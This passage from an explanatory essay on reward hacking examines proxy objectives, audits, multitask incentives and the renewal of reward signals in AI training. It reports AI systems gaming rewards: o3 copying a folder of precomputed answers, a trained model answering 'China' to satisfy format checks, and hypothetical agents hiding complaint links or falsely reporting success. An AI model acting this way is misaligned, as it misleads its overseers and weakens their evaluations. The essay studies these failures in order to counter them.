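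The other remedy is repeated correction. At regular intervals, a person looks at the state of the world and then leaves the proxy alone, replaces it or switches the agent off. This doesn't help against an arbitrary agent, which might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the first check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which lowers an omitted attribute only when this frees resources for the proxy. They prove that if the person builds the proxy from the attributes that are currently worth most per unit of resource, every small gain on it is also a gain on the true objective. This stops being true once the agent has changed the world enough, so the agent must work slowly enough for the person to check and step in before then.

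On the website, an attribute is worth more per unit of attention when there is less of it, so revenue and engagement are the right proxy at the start. When all four attributes reach 5, there is nothing more to gain and the person should stop the agent.

A delay in seeing the true objective can erase this gain. Suppose the agent raises revenue and engagement by half a point each per day, and so reaches the best point after eight days. If the person's information is four days old, the agent stops when revenue and engagement are at 7 instead of 5, and the total value falls back to 16. A slower agent would lose less. If it raised each by a tenth of a point per day, the same delay would leave the total at about 19.9.

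Correction works here because the person sees much more than the agent does. The agent never handles more than two attributes, but at every check the person has to compare all four, including well-being, which the designers left out because it was hard to measure. Correction also requires that the agent not interfere with the person's ability to change the proxy.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites Neth's criticism that this model covers only proxies with missing attributes, although a proxy might include every attribute in simplified form. The paper examines proxies that agree with human values almost everywhere. In one example, two trains approach a junction with two switches, and one of the four possible settings causes a crash. An agent could value the other three settings exactly as people do and still rate the crash highest.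 The paper proves that if people consider no outcome perfect, a single wrongly valued outcome is enough to allow a catastrophic proxy. Twenty switches have over a million settings, and a test would have to cover all of them to rule out such a proxy. The proof shows that such a proxy could pass a less complete test, but not that training is likely to produce one.

### How much designers would have to say in advance

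*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* measures the same difficulty in bits. For a highly capable agent that receives a fixed proxy before it starts work, the information that the proxy must contain about the true reward is at least

(1 / attainability) × D

Attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring about an outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. It is calculated for the most attainable outcome. D is a KL divergence that compares the lowest acceptable value with the value that would result from maximising an unrelated reward. It grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer.

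The two factors multiply because the designers can't know which outcomes will be possible. If any given outcome is possible only once in a million cases, describing one good outcome is of little use. The designers need something like a list of a million good outcomes, so that the agent can choose one it can reach.

In an invented example, the lowest acceptable value is 0.5 and an unrelated reward achieves 0.001, so D is about 4 bits. If attainability is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, which is only half a megabyte. The requirement becomes prohibitive if good outcomes are far rarer. Marklund and colleagues think they are far rarer for an agent that maintains a company's software, where an outcome includes every future request and log entry. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a plan might need millions or billions of them.

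That estimate assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. The paper also considers outcomes that fall into groups of equal value and argues that this would hardly reduce the total. But people's values have much more structure than that. Someone who objects to one blackout will object to nearly all of them, and a designer can say so in a sentence. The bound is more convincing as an account of why patching individual failures doesn't scale than as an estimate of how many bits real designers need.

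Far fewer bits can be enough for a limited agent. The paper assumes that an untrained agent is useless but harmless, since causing a catastrophe takes skill. If a limited agent stays close to untrained behaviour and only slightly favours what the proxy rewards, even a crude proxy can make it a little better than an untrained one. The agent never reaches the extreme outcomes that the proxy misjudges, so the designers don't have to describe them.

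The bound applies only to objectives that designers fix in advance. If people keep updating the proxy, they can give feedback on situations as they arise and needn't plan for every possibility. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether this prevents catastrophe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result is an encouraging partial answer, but it depends on the agent being efficient and slow and the person being observant.

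### Using a sample of true scores

Developers of language models can often obtain some true scores, and a fairly small sample can be enough to choose how hard to optimise the proxy. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a set of answers with both proxy and true scores to find the best n for best-of-n sampling.

This doesn't require a new experiment for every n. Suppose, for example, that the developers rank answers by proxy score and find that the bottom half are bad, those between the 50th and 95th percentiles are good, and the top 5% are bad despite their high scores. Best-of-n returns a good answer if all n samples fall below the 95th percentile and at least one is above the 50th, which has probability 0.95ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ for any n.

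| n | Chance of a good answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 50 | 8% |

The best choice is n = 4. Khalaf and colleagues prove that the true score has at most one turning point, which makes the search easier because there are no minor peaks where it could stop too early. HedgeTune can also tune a softer version of the method, which sometimes returns an answer that doesn't have the highest proxy score.

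The sample has to include the answers that cause the trouble. If it misses them, as a small sample easily could with Dandapanthula and colleagues' judge, the calculated curve keeps rising with n and the developers choose an n that is far too large.

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, use true scores during training to decide when a secondary reward has stopped being useful. Their main reward, which stays on throughout, matches the final evaluation, such as whether the model predicts the correct criminal charge. Six further rewards cover matters such as output format, writing style and whether the statutes cited exist. The training program handles them as follows:

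1. It switches on one of the further rewards.
2. At regular intervals, it scores the model on a held-out set of cases that it doesn't train on.
3. If the best held-out score has hardly improved over a set number of evaluations, it switches that reward off.
4. It restores the model to its best-scoring version from that period and switches on the next reward.

On a benchmark of 3,462 real court cases, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score was 0.641 before training. Supervised training raised it to 0.767, and the reinforcement learning stage that included this procedure raised it to 0.779. The second improvement is small, and some of it presumably came from ordinary training on the main reward. The procedure is still sensible, because a reward for correct formatting provides little training signal once the model formats everything correctly.

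### Audits that get worse as the agent improves

That kind of success can make an audit misleading. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studies tasks with two requirements, where a separate checker tests one. In a set of school maths problems, an answer counts as a success if it is correct and in the requested format, but the checker looks only at the format. Developers might audit this checker by measuring how often it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

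The result depends on q, the share of failures that already have the right format:

audit score = (1 − q) × own + q × cross

Here "own" is how well the checker separates successes from badly formatted answers, and "cross" is how well it separates successes from well-formatted wrong answers. A perfect format checker scores 1 on "own" and 0.5 on "cross", because it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Its audit score is therefore 1 − q/2.

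Before training, q was 0.16, so a perfect checker would have scored 0.92. Training taught the model to format its answers, which raised q to 0.96 and lowered a perfect checker's score to 0.52. The checker that Cieślak and Łubiński used scored 0.92 before training and 0.51 after, although it still recognised badly formatted answers almost perfectly.

Retraining a checker because its audit score has fallen can make it worse at its job. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this with checkers that judge whether programs for processing heart recordings stay within speed and memory limits. They simulated a rule that retrains a checker on the improved model's outputs, labelled by overall success, whenever its audit score falls by 0.05. The rule triggered retraining in all four test settings, even though every checker still judged the limits perfectly. Retraining lowered the checkers' average score on the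 limits from 1.00 to 0.72. When the retrained checkers then helped choose among 16 candidate programs, the share of chosen programs that broke the limits rose from 14.8% to 17.9%, and the share that succeeded fell from 53.0% to 49.1%. Retraining did not do this damage when the labels recorded whether programs met the limits and the training data also included programs from the earlier model, which still made the relevant mistakes.

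The direct solution is to audit the checker on failures of the kind it is meant to catch, but these become scarce as the agent improves. By Cieślak and Łubiński's formula, about 440 such failures are enough to estimate the checker's performance to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. To find that many, developers would have to label about 520 random failures at q = 0.16 and about 11,000 at q = 0.96. Once the agent stops producing such failures altogether, a random sample of its current work will contain none, so developers have to keep old ones or create new ones.

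### How large an audit has to be

An audit of the agent itself may look for a general decline in quality or for rare, serious failures. For a general decline, suppose the support firm knows the average quality of its agent's past replies and wants to notice if the average falls by a tenth of a standard deviation. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, in either direction, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. The number of replies it must review is

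((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.1)² = 784

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a fall half as large would take four times as many replies, or 3,136. If the firm has to estimate the past average from a sample of equal size, each sample needs 1,568 replies to detect the original fall.

This audit isn't much use against rare failures. If one reply in 1,000 reveals a customer's private details, a sample of 784 will contain no such reply 46% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the firm needs a sample large enough that a rate of 1 in 1,000 would leave it clean at most 5% of the time:

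0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This gives n = 2,995, or about 3,000 replies without a failure. If one reply fails, the firm needs about 4,740 replies with no other failures to support the same claim.

Both calculations hold only if reviewers recognise every failure they see. If they miss half, 3,000 clean reviews support an upper limit of only 1 in 500 on the failure rate. The sample also has to come from the agent set up as the firm will use it, because switching to best-of-n selection after the audit can make a rare failure common.

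### When a held-out score becomes a target

A held-out score is one the agent doesn't train on, but developers who use it to choose between versions of the agent are still optimising for it. Suppose the firm has twenty equally good versions and scores each on 784 replies. Each average has a standard error of about 0.036 standard deviations. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring version will look about 0.067 standard deviations better than it is, which is enough to hide two-thirds of the fall the audit was meant to detect. Versions from one training run tend to have similar errors, so the real bias would probably be smaller. Repeated testing also causes false alarms. Twenty independent audits, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

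Scoring the chosen version on new replies removes this kind of error, which comes from luck, but not errors in the reviewers' judgement. If the reviewers overrate confident replies, each round of selection favours a more confident agent, and they will overrate the new replies too.

This can happen even if nobody retrains the model. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) notes that developers can carry what they learned from a score into later work through a revised prompt, a shared memory or a tuned selection setting. The prompt change that made an agent's explanations match its judge's vocabulary would have affected the wording in every later case. Wahi concludes that developers need evidence of quality that is independent of the score they are optimising.

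Hu and colleagues' held-out score is no longer independent in this sense, because the training program uses it at every evaluation to decide which version to restore. They avoid the problem by reporting their results on separate test sets. Developers who use HedgeTune need a similar precaution. If they calculate the average true score at the chosen n from the same scores they used to choose n, the average will be slightly too high, and only new true scores can correct it. A separate test set also stops being independent as soon as developers change the model in response to a disappointing result, because the set is then part of the selection process.

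## How restraints fail when the agent optimises around them

Suppose the support firm starts subtracting complaints from its agent's reward. The agent may take more care with angry customers and less with the private data in their files, which the firm doesn't measure. This is displacement, a shift of effort or damage to qualities that no signal measures. The secondary signal may also become a new target if the agent pursues a low complaint count for its own sake, for example by granting every refund a customer asks for. Or the agent may leave the complaints link out of its replies, so that the count no longer shows how many customers it has failed. Penalties and hard limits can fail in all three ways. So can stopping rules, if developers keep the versions of an agent that never trigger them.

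### Rewarding one task among several

Economists first studied displacement in people. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking, and preferred a fixed salary.

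In the model, an agent divides his attention among several tasks, and how burdensome he finds the work depends only on the total. He enjoys working up to a point, so for a fixed wage he will work that much and divide his attention however his employer asks. The main example is a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless to her if he neglects those entirely. Any bonus for punctuality leads him to put all his attention there. A negative bonus makes him ignore the schedule and work less. Among contracts that pay a fixed wage plus a set amount per unit of punctuality, the best one therefore has no bonus, however accurately the homeowner can measure delays.

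The multitask model's result holds even if the contractor is indifferent to risk, which matters for AI agents because the informativeness principle depends on a worker who dislikes risk.

A zero bonus is an extreme case, in which the two tasks compete completely for attention. More generally, if the employer can measure the first task perfectly and the second not at all, and the agent does some of both, the best bonus per unit of the first task is

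B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of slightly more effort on each task. C₂₂ is how quickly the second task becomes harder as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much work on the first task adds to that difficulty. If both values are 1 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.6, the best bonus for the first task is 0.4. If the second task is worth 2 instead, the best bonus is −0.2, so the employer should discourage the first task even though she values it. If both values are 1 but work on the first task makes the second easier, with a ratio of −0.5, the best bonus is 1.5, which is more than the first task is worth. Displacement therefore depends on how the tasks interact. If checking facts also helps the support agent to write clearly, a reward for accuracy will improve clarity too.

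The fixed wage works only because the contractor does useful work without a bonus. Similarly, designers can optimise a language model lightly if it already answers customers reasonably well. This doesn't work for an agent that starts from random behaviour, because it learns nothing without a reward.

Besides weakening incentives, employers can restrict competing activities, which Holmström and Milgrom describe as a substitute for performance pay. In his Nobel lecture, Holmström also recommends separating jobs by how easy they are to measure. The support firm could train one agent hard for accuracy in sorting tickets, which is easy to check, and have a second, lightly optimised agent write the replies.

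### A theorem about unmeasured qualities

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents and argue that reward hacking is inevitable under any finite evaluation. They start from five premises:

1. The agent's work has at least two qualities that matter.
2. The evaluation has fewer dimensions than the work has qualities.
3. The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
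4. The agent has limited resources to divide among the qualities.
5. Tools that an agent can combine add qualities to check, at least one for each tool and one for each interacting pair.

The main theorem uses the first four, together with an assumption about how the agent behaves. The agent acts as if it cared partly about the evaluation and partly about what its designers want. The share that comes from the evaluation is λ, which here has nothing to do with a penalty rate. If the designers give a quality a true weight of w and the evaluation rewards it with weight r, the agent's effective weight is

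λr + (1 − λ)w

for a measured quality and (1 − λ)w for an unmeasured one. Each quality improves with the effort spent on it, with diminishing returns.

Under these assumptions, the agent never gives an unmeasured quality more effort than the best allocation would, and normally gives it less. The total value is also lower than the best possible. The proof uses the ratio of each quality's effective weight to its true weight. This ratio is lowest for unmeasured qualities, so effort moves away from them.

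Wang and Huang intended premises that no alignment researcher would deny. The first, third and fourth are hard to dispute, but the second is too broad for their formula for effective weights. It covers any evaluation that condenses many qualities into fewer numbers, while the formula assumes that the evaluation measures some qualities separately and ignores the rest. A single score equal to the correctly weighted sum of all the qualities satisfies the second premise, yet an agent that maximised it would choose the best allocation.

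Wang and Huang answer a similar objection by pointing out that a single score can steer an agent in only one direction. But the true objective in their model is also a single weighted sum, so one direction is enough if it is the right one. The theorem covers evaluations that leave out some quality. Most real evaluations probably do that or weight something wrongly, so the practical conclusion often holds. The cause is those flaws, though, rather than the use of a single score.

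The model also assumes that effort on one quality does not improve the others. Wang and Huang acknowledge that the loss shrinks when qualities improve together, as accuracy and clarity might.

The theorem proves only that the agent falls short of the best possible allocation, which is true even of an agent that achieves 99% of the best possible value. No quality in the model can fall below zero, so the agent can never do worse than one that does nothing, and the theorem does not show that it causes harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result is more alarming, because neglected attributes can lower the total without limit, but it needs different assumptions.

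### What a second measurement changes

An invented example shows what a secondary signal does in this model. The support firm cares equally about speed, accuracy and care with private data. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the agent has three units of effort. Let λ be 0.8, and let the evaluation put a weight of 1 on whatever it measures. A measured quality has an effective weight of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, and an unmeasured one has 0.2. The agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights. If the firm measures only speed, the agent spends 1/1.08 of its effort on speed, or about 2.78 units.

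| The firm measures | Speed | Accuracy | Care with data | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Speed | 1.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| Speed and accuracy | 1.21 | 1.21 | 0.24 | 2.67 |
| All three | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

Measuring accuracy as well as speed recovers half of the lost value. It also lowers care with data from 0.33 to 0.24, because the agent now gives accuracy full weight when it divides its effort. The second signal therefore helps a firm that only wants the highest total value, but it makes the agent unacceptable if privacy law requires care with data to stay above 0.3.

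The firm can do better by weakening both rewards. Lowering the weights on speed and accuracy from 1 to 0.75 raises care with data to just over 0.30 and the total to 2.71. A smaller λ helps too. If λ were 0.4, measuring only speed would still give a total of 2.91.

The first row is weak support for measuring nothing because it depends on two generous assumptions. The agent always uses its whole budget, and whatever it does without evaluation matches the firm's priorities exactly. Holmstrom and Milgrom make similar assumptions about their contractor. The row does show that adding measurements need not reduce the loss steadily, since the first measurement increases it.

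Wang and Huang suggest that developers predict displacement before deployment by dividing each quality's effective weight by its true weight. In the example, this index is 1 for a measured quality and 0.2 for an unmeasured one, which correctly shows where effort will go. However, one of their corollaries, that an agent neglects a measured quality whose reward weight is below its true weight, is too strong. If the firm measures only speed and gives it a weight of 0.5, the index for speed is 0.6, yet the agent puts 2.45 units of effort into speed, where the best allocation would put 1. The index is therefore useful only for comparing qualities with each other.

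### Whether more tools make it worse

The fifth premise supports a second theorem, about agents with many tools. With T tools, there are at least

T + α × T(T − 1)/2

qualities to check, where α is the share of pairs that interact. If every pair interacts, ten tools produce 55 qualities and twenty produce 210. Designers who can afford only a fixed number of checks per tool will cover an ever smaller share of them. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking grows without bound as agents gain tools.

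The premise requires every new tool to interact with a fixed share of the existing ones. That is plausible for a small set of tools but doubtful for a large one. If each tool works with at most five others, twenty tools have at most 50 interacting pairs rather than the 190 possible, and the number of pairs grows only in proportion to the number of tools.

Even if coverage falls towards zero, the loss need not grow. In the same model, with five measured qualities that each have a reward weight of 1, the agent achieves 75% of the best possible value when there are 30 qualities in all. It achieves 90% when there are 300, because the five measured qualities take a smaller share of the effort. If the designers instead raise the five weights until they add up to the total number of qualities, the result reverses, and the agent achieves 49% of the best value with 30 qualities and 16% with 300. In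 this model, tools are most dangerous when designers respond to them by rewarding the same few measurements more strongly.

Wang and Huang propose testing this directly by giving the same model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring the qualities that the evaluation ignores, but they leave the test for future work. The nearest evidence comes from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), the source of the comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero. Thaman gave 13 models the same tools and varied how many dependent tasks they had to complete in a row. Exploits were more frequent in longer chains, which suggests that longer work creates more opportunities to exploit loopholes, but this doesn't isolate the effect of tools.

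Thaman also reduced the exploit rate by 87.7%, from about 6.5% to 0.8%, by making the test environment harder to exploit. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had found a folder of precomputed answers and copied them. With the folder gone, it solved the task honestly. These changes didn't lower the share of tasks the models completed, and they required no separate check for each pair of tools. They resemble an employer's restrictions on competing activities. But the exploit rate counts only the shortcuts that Thaman's rules recognise, so the models could have switched to others that the rules miss.

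### When the check becomes the goal

In displacement, the agent may improve what the signal measures, but an agent can also improve the measurement alone. In his lecture, Holmström describes how the American bank Wells Fargo measured its branch managers' sales every day. Some managers opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties.

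In his simplest model of this, the measured result is the sum of real work and manipulation, and only the real work has any value. Suppose an agent who puts in an amount e of real work bears a cost of e²/2, and manipulation is k times as easy, so that the same amount costs e²/(2k). If the employer pays a rate of a per unit of measured result, the agent does a units of real work and k × a units of manipulation. The value of the work minus all the costs is highest when

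a = 1/(1 + k)

The best rate is one half when manipulation is as easy as real work, and one fifth when it is four times as easy. In the first case, a rate of 1 would waste the entire benefit. A secondary signal that an agent can easily manipulate can therefore support only a weak reward or penalty.

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, show that a model trained hard on easily checked requirements can learn to meet them without doing what the user asked. A limit on word repetition or a required format is a sensible condition to place on an answer, but IFTrain, a common training set, gives full reward to any answer that meets all such conditions, whether or not it does the task. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on this reward. By step 180 the reward had reached its maximum and the median answer had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390 the median was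 18. When asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution with no word repeated more than four times, the model answered "China" and received full reward.

Goldstein and colleagues built an alternative training set in which a language model also judges whether each part of a document covers the required content. When the same model was trained on this set, its median answer stayed between 389 and 533.5 words. Length alone doesn't show quality, but the model's scores on two outside benchmarks also rose slightly, by 0.9 and 0.3 percentage points, whereas training on IFTrain lowered them by 1.8 and 0.8. The two sets contain different tasks, so the content checks may not account for the whole difference. They are still the most likely explanation, because a version of the new set with a format closer to IFTrain's also avoided the collapse.

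The content checks miss some bad answers. Human annotators reviewed 305 of the judge's decisions and rejected 78 of the answers, 45 of which the judge had accepted. With longer training or a stronger model, the agent might learn which bad answers the judge accepts.

An added signal may also need limits of its own. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that compares two answers in writing before it chooses the better one. At first they rewarded it only for choosing correctly, and it drifted towards making right choices for poor reasons, such as an answer's length. The share of correct choices whose stated reasons didn't match the reference evidence, which they call spurious correctness, rose from 11.5% to 21.6%.

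They therefore added a reward for naming the differences that mattered. A larger model had prepared a reference list for each pair of answers, and the researchers kept only lists that led to the correct choice. This signal invites padding, since a model that lists dozens of differences will match some by luck. It also invites vagueness, since one broad remark might match several items on the list. The researchers responded with three rules:

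- a budget, which counts no more claims than the reference list contains
- one-to-one matching, so that each claim can match only one item
- multiplication of the two rewards, so that good reasons earn nothing if the choice is wrong

The table compares versions of the training. The last column gives accuracy on RM-Bench, a separate test of whether a reward model scores substance above style.

| Training reward | Spurious correctness | Differences listed | RM-Bench accuracy |
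|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 11.5% | 3.2 | 73.5% |
| Correct choice only | 21.6% | 2.5 | 71.8% |
| Both rewards, added together | 10.2% | 3.8 | 74.0% |
| All rules except the budget | 6.8% | 8.1 | 75.2% |
| All rules except one-to-one matching | 9.4% | 3.5 | 74.5% |
| All three rules | 5.1% | 3.3 | 76.1% |

Without the budget, the model listed more than twice as many differences, so it was clearly padding. The padding did only modest damage, since even this version did much better than the one trained on the choice alone. Spurious correctness is a favourable test for the method because training rewarded the model for matching this kind of evidence. All six versions rank in the same order on RM-Bench, which is a more independent test.

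### When the signal stops being informative

Penalising visible signs of misbehaviour can remove those signs without stopping the misbehaviour. Designers then lose both their restraint on the problem and their means of noticing it.

Suppose the support agent fails 100 customers a day and one in five complains, so the firm receives 20 complaints. After the firm penalises complaints, the agent stops linking to the complaint form, and the same 100 failures produce only two complaints. If the firm still assumes that one failure in five leads to a complaint, it will infer that the agent now fails ten customers a day, and it would be less misled if it had no complaints data. Bonham and Riggs-Cragun's discount for an imperfect measurement doesn't correct this error, because the agent in their model has no reason to change how the measurement relates to the true outcome.

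Self-reports lose their value especially fast. In a model from *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), an agent earns a bonus whenever it reports success on a task. If nobody verifies the reports, any bonus, however small, makes reporting success every time the agent's best strategy. An agent that succeeds at 70% of its tasks then reports success on all of them, so the firm learns nothing from the reports.

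Random checks can restore some of the information. If the bonus is one point and the firm verifies one report in ten, a false report earns the bonus nine times in ten, so the penalty for a detected false report has to exceed nine points before false reports lose points on average. This works only where the firm can determine whether the reports it checks are true.

Wang and Huang conjecture that the problem gets worse as agents become more capable. More complex work is harder to evaluate, even if the agent doesn't hide any faults. They suggest that above some level of capability, an agent would also gain by using some of its resources to weaken the evaluation, and further capability could then make the result worse for its designers. They haven't proved that such a threshold exists in general, and they offer no experiment. The claim that more complex work is harder to evaluate seems plausible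 even without a threshold, and it is enough to make a signal validated on a weaker agent unreliable for a stronger one.

### Keeping a signal out of training

One response is to measure something without training on it, so that the agent has no direct reason to distort it. The outside benchmarks served this purpose for Goldstein and colleagues, and their scores fell while the training reward was at its maximum. But after 180 steps, the two scores had each dropped by less than two points, even though the median answer in the training team's own checks had lost three-quarters of its length. Reading a few answers would have revealed the problem sooner.

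*EvoRS* (2026) applies the same principle to a system that revises its own rewards as the agent changes. The researchers counted signs of reward hacking in writing tasks but hid the categories they counted from the component that designs the rewards. Hacking increased both with fixed rewards and with a rival method that updates its grading criteria. It stayed lower with *EvoRS* and fell further after the system revised its rewards. The component never saw the categories, so it can't have achieved this by tailoring the rewards to them.

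A hidden signal restrains an agent only when somebody acts on it, but acting on it repeatedly makes it part of the selection process, as happens with held-out scores. Designers also have to spend resources on measurements that don't directly improve the agent.

### Combining signals with different errors

Several signals are harder to game than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose a bad reply has a 20% chance of passing any one check. If three checks have independent errors, it has a 0.8% chance of passing them all. An agent that tries 18 bad replies against a single check has a 98% chance of getting at least one through. Against three independent checks, it needs about 500 tries for the same chance. If all three checks share the same blind spot, as the members of an ensemble often do, it still needs only 18.

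The experiments with *LIFT* and *RIGHTDIFF* support combining different kinds of check. Goldstein and colleagues used ordinary programs to verify word counts and formats, and a language model to judge content. A one-word answer can satisfy the programs but is unlikely to satisfy the model. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, spurious correctness rose whenever they removed one of the three rules, so each rule seems to have blocked something the others missed.

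Adding checks produces more false alarms. If each of three independent checks wrongly rejects 5% of good replies, together they reject about 14%. Each check also takes time and computing power, and Chen and colleagues' reward model has to write a full comparison where a simpler one produces a single number. More signals don't prevent displacement either. In the example with speed, accuracy and care with data, the additional measurement was perfectly accurate, and its accuracy drew effort away from the quality nobody measured.

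### Renewing the signal

Designers can also replace a signal as it becomes less reliable. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested this for reward models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons of the latest agent's answers, trained a new reward model on them and trained the agent again. The new comparisons covered the unusual answers that the previous round of optimisation had produced, where the old reward model was least reliable.

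Over-optimisation decreased with each round. The improvement slowed after the third round for most versions of the method, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every version. The models were small even for 2025. As in Gao and colleagues' work, a larger reward model supplied the "human" judgements, so the experiment can't show whether renewal corrects errors that human judges make.

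Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the other choices of data, but the training takes more compute with every round. Agents that continued from an earlier, over-optimised version often failed to recover. Restarting from the original model each time was more reliable, although it discarded anything useful the agent had learned.

Human comparisons are expensive, so some developers update the restraints automatically. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a second language model searches the agent's answers during training for new patterns of reward hacking, concentrating on answers that training is about to reinforce. It writes a rule against each pattern it finds, and a judge applies these rules to later answers. Automated revision also seems to have helped *EvoRS* on CoSER, a benchmark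 for role-playing. Training with *EvoRS* raised the score from 64.5 to 66.4, while training with a rival method that grades answers against written criteria lowered it to 62.0.

Automated renewal can correct only what the second model detects. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent and an evaluator that adapt to each other may settle on a new form of hacking that the evaluator misses. New penalties would then stop appearing, just as they would if the agent had stopped hacking. To tell these cases apart, developers need a measurement from outside the loop, such as a new sample of human judgements, and they have to repeat it whenever the agent changes substantially.
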